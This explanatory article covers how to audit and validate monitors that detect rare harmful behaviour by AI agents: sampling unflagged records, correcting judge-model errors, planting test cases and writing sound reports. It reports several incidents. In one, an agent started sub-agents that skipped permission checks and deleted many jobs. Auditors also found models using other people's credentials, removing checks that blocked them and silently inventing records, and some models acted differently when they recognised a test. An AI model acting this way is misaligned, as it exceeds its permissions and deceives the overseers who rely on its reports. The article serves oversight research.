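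The 0.2% rate may already be out of date. At the end of August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had expanded offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

The rate was zero for some traffic. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic did not log the AI use of one employee, who gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff discovered the deletion because the jobs were missing.

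### Sampling by score

An audit works better if it concentrates on records that the detector almost flagged. Suppose there are a million unflagged records and enough money to review 50,000. Instead of reviewing 5% of everything, the company could review half of the 50,000 records with the highest scores, and use the other 25,000 reviews on a random sample of the remaining 950,000. A miss found among the high scores then stands for two, and one found elsewhere stands for 38:

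estimated misses = 2 × (high-scoring misses found) + 38 × (other misses found)

This estimate is right on average wherever the misses are. Its random error depends on how well the score ranks them.

| Where the 10 misses are | Uniform: standard error | Uniform: finds none | Weighted: standard error | Weighted: finds none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All among the high scores | 14 | 60% | 3 | 0.1% |
| 8 high, 2 elsewhere | 14 | 60% | 9 | 0.4% |
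| 2 high, 8 elsewhere | 14 | 60% | 17 | 20% |
| All elsewhere | 14 | 60% | 19 | 77% |

If most missed records scored just below the threshold, weighted sampling almost guarantees that the audit finds at least one, and it makes the estimate more precise. If the score is uninformative about the harm in question, as with the wrong paracetamol dose, the company would do better with a uniform sample. It cannot know in advance which case applies, so it should keep a substantial number of reviews for low-scoring records and give every such record some chance of selection.

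### Errors in the labels

The arithmetic so far has mostly assumed correct labels. A company auditing 50,000 records will probably use a language model to label them. If the model mislabels 0.1% of harmless records as harmful, the audit will count about 50 misses that are not real. In a uniform 5% audit, the count is multiplied by 20 to estimate the total for the whole log, so these errors add about 1,000 misses to the estimate for a log that might have ten.

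There is a standard correction:

true rate = (observed rate − judge's false-alarm rate) / (judge's recall − judge's false-alarm rate)

Correcting the judge's count for its error rates is of little use when harmful records are rare. Suppose ten records per million are harmful, and the judge has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It will call about 1,009 records per million harmful. If the company believes the false-alarm rate is 0.09%, it will estimate 121 harmful records per million. If it believes the rate is 0.11%, the estimate will be negative. Having people read the 50 or so records that the judge called harmful is cheaper and far more reliable.

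People cannot do the same for the harmful records the judge missed, because these are mixed in with the records it labelled harmless, which make up nearly the whole set. Suppose a test set has 100 harmful records, but the judge labels only 60 of them harmful. A detector built on a similar model flags 54 of those 60 and none of the other 40. Its measured recall is 90%, but its true recall is 54%. A judge is therefore a poor choice if it comes from the same model family as the detector or sees only the evidence the detector saw.

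Anthropic had to rely on a judge model after its biological-weapons filters were off for nearly a year in chats with contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the setting that disabled the filters also disabled the logging of flags. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search every human message from the period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. According to ai.rud.is, 62 of the flagged transcripts did not come from red-teaming (authorised attempts to get past the safeguards), and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in those 62.

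This dealt with Sonnet 5's false alarms but not with any misuse it missed. With no misuse found in 133 million exchanges, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the misuse rate of 23 per billion exchanges at perfect recall and 45 per billion at 50%. But the exchanges came from only about 50,000 people, and a serious attacker would have needed many exchanges. Counting people instead gives an upper bound of 60 per million people, even with perfect recall.

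Labels can be missing for flagged cases too. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 successful appeals. About 11% of appeals succeeded, overturning only 0.4% of bans. The share of mistaken bans could be anywhere between these figures, or outside them if appeal reviewers made mistakes. Spammers with thousands of accounts may not bother to appeal, and some innocent people may not either. Checking a few hundred randomly chosen bans would give a better estimate of precision than the 398,000 appeals do.

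### Planted cases

A company can also measure recall by planting records it knows are harmful and counting how many the detector flags. If the detector flags all 60 planted records, the rule of three puts its miss rate for such records below 3/60, so its recall is probably at least 95%. This estimate applies only to harm like that in the planted records, so a test with 60 obvious password thefts doesn't measure how well the detector catches subtle dosage errors.

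Planted cases should also go through the whole system, including the sampling and the human reviewers. A monitor that recognises 95% of the harm it reads, but reads only 0.2% of traffic, will find 0.19% of the harm. A report can easily leave unclear how much of the system was tested. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* in April 2026, Anthropic clarified that its red-teaming had covered one key component of the monitoring system, not the full system.

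Attackers who adapt can find weaknesses that a fixed set of cases would miss. ai.rud.is reports that a METR employee spent three weeks in February and March attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI describes giving "auditor" agents a lot of computing power to search for ways to make a model misbehave. The auditors change the task or its environment, watch the model's response and adjust their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user.

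OpenAI also uses these cases to test whether its safeguards would detect and contain the behaviour. They are good test material because a capable model produced them in a realistic task. But their number can't be used to estimate how often the behaviour occurs, because the auditors kept changing the conditions until they got it.

### Behaviour in tests and in production

A model may behave differently, and sometimes worse, when it recognises a test, which affects both the base rate and the recall that a company measures. In an OpenAI study of whether agents respect warnings, models with a high rate of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about what a test is for) respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that models' beliefs about what the test measures help explain the gap. For example, a model might decide that ignoring the warning is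 part of the exercise.

The models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in production, so tests can be useful for comparing models even when their rates of misbehaviour are wrong. But a company needs an accurate base rate to calculate precision. Since OpenAI's result went against expectation, there is no safe rule for whether to adjust the test rate up or down.

Recall could also suffer if models in tests often write that a task looks artificial before they break a rule. A detector trained on those runs could learn to recognise the remark instead of the violation, and would then do well on new tests but badly on real traffic. OpenAI does not report this happening, but comparing recall on test runs with recall on confirmed production cases would reveal it.

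Tests can narrow the gap by starting from real work, as OpenAI's deployment simulation does with chat conversations. For agents, a separate language model also simulates the tool results, using a snapshot of the code and the original session's tool calls. Models are easier to compare this way because they are all given the same tasks. But a simulated result that contradicts an earlier one can still reveal that the session is a test, and OpenAI expects models to get better at detecting this.

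Production data also have gaps. OpenAI points out that rare failures may take a long time to appear, that monitors may miss them, and that its employees' work may not resemble other people's. When a safeguard blocks an action, the log cannot show what the model would have done next. Confirmed incidents might fall because the model or the safeguards have improved, or because the monitor has got worse.

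### What a detector report should state

Wang and colleagues conclude that claims based on agent logs need supporting evidence, a reference to judge them against and a procedure for validating them. For a detector of rare harm, a credible report should state at least the following:

- what counts as one record, and what share of each kind of traffic the detector actually read
- recall and the false-alarm rate for each kind of harm, with the number of records behind each figure
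- the base rate in real use, where it came from, and the precision that follows from it
- how many flags reviewers can read, and the recall at that number
- how many unflagged records someone audited, how they were chosen, and what the audit found
- who or what supplied the labels, and how often people checked them
- which parts of the system the tests covered, and whether the harmful records were real, planted or produced in a test
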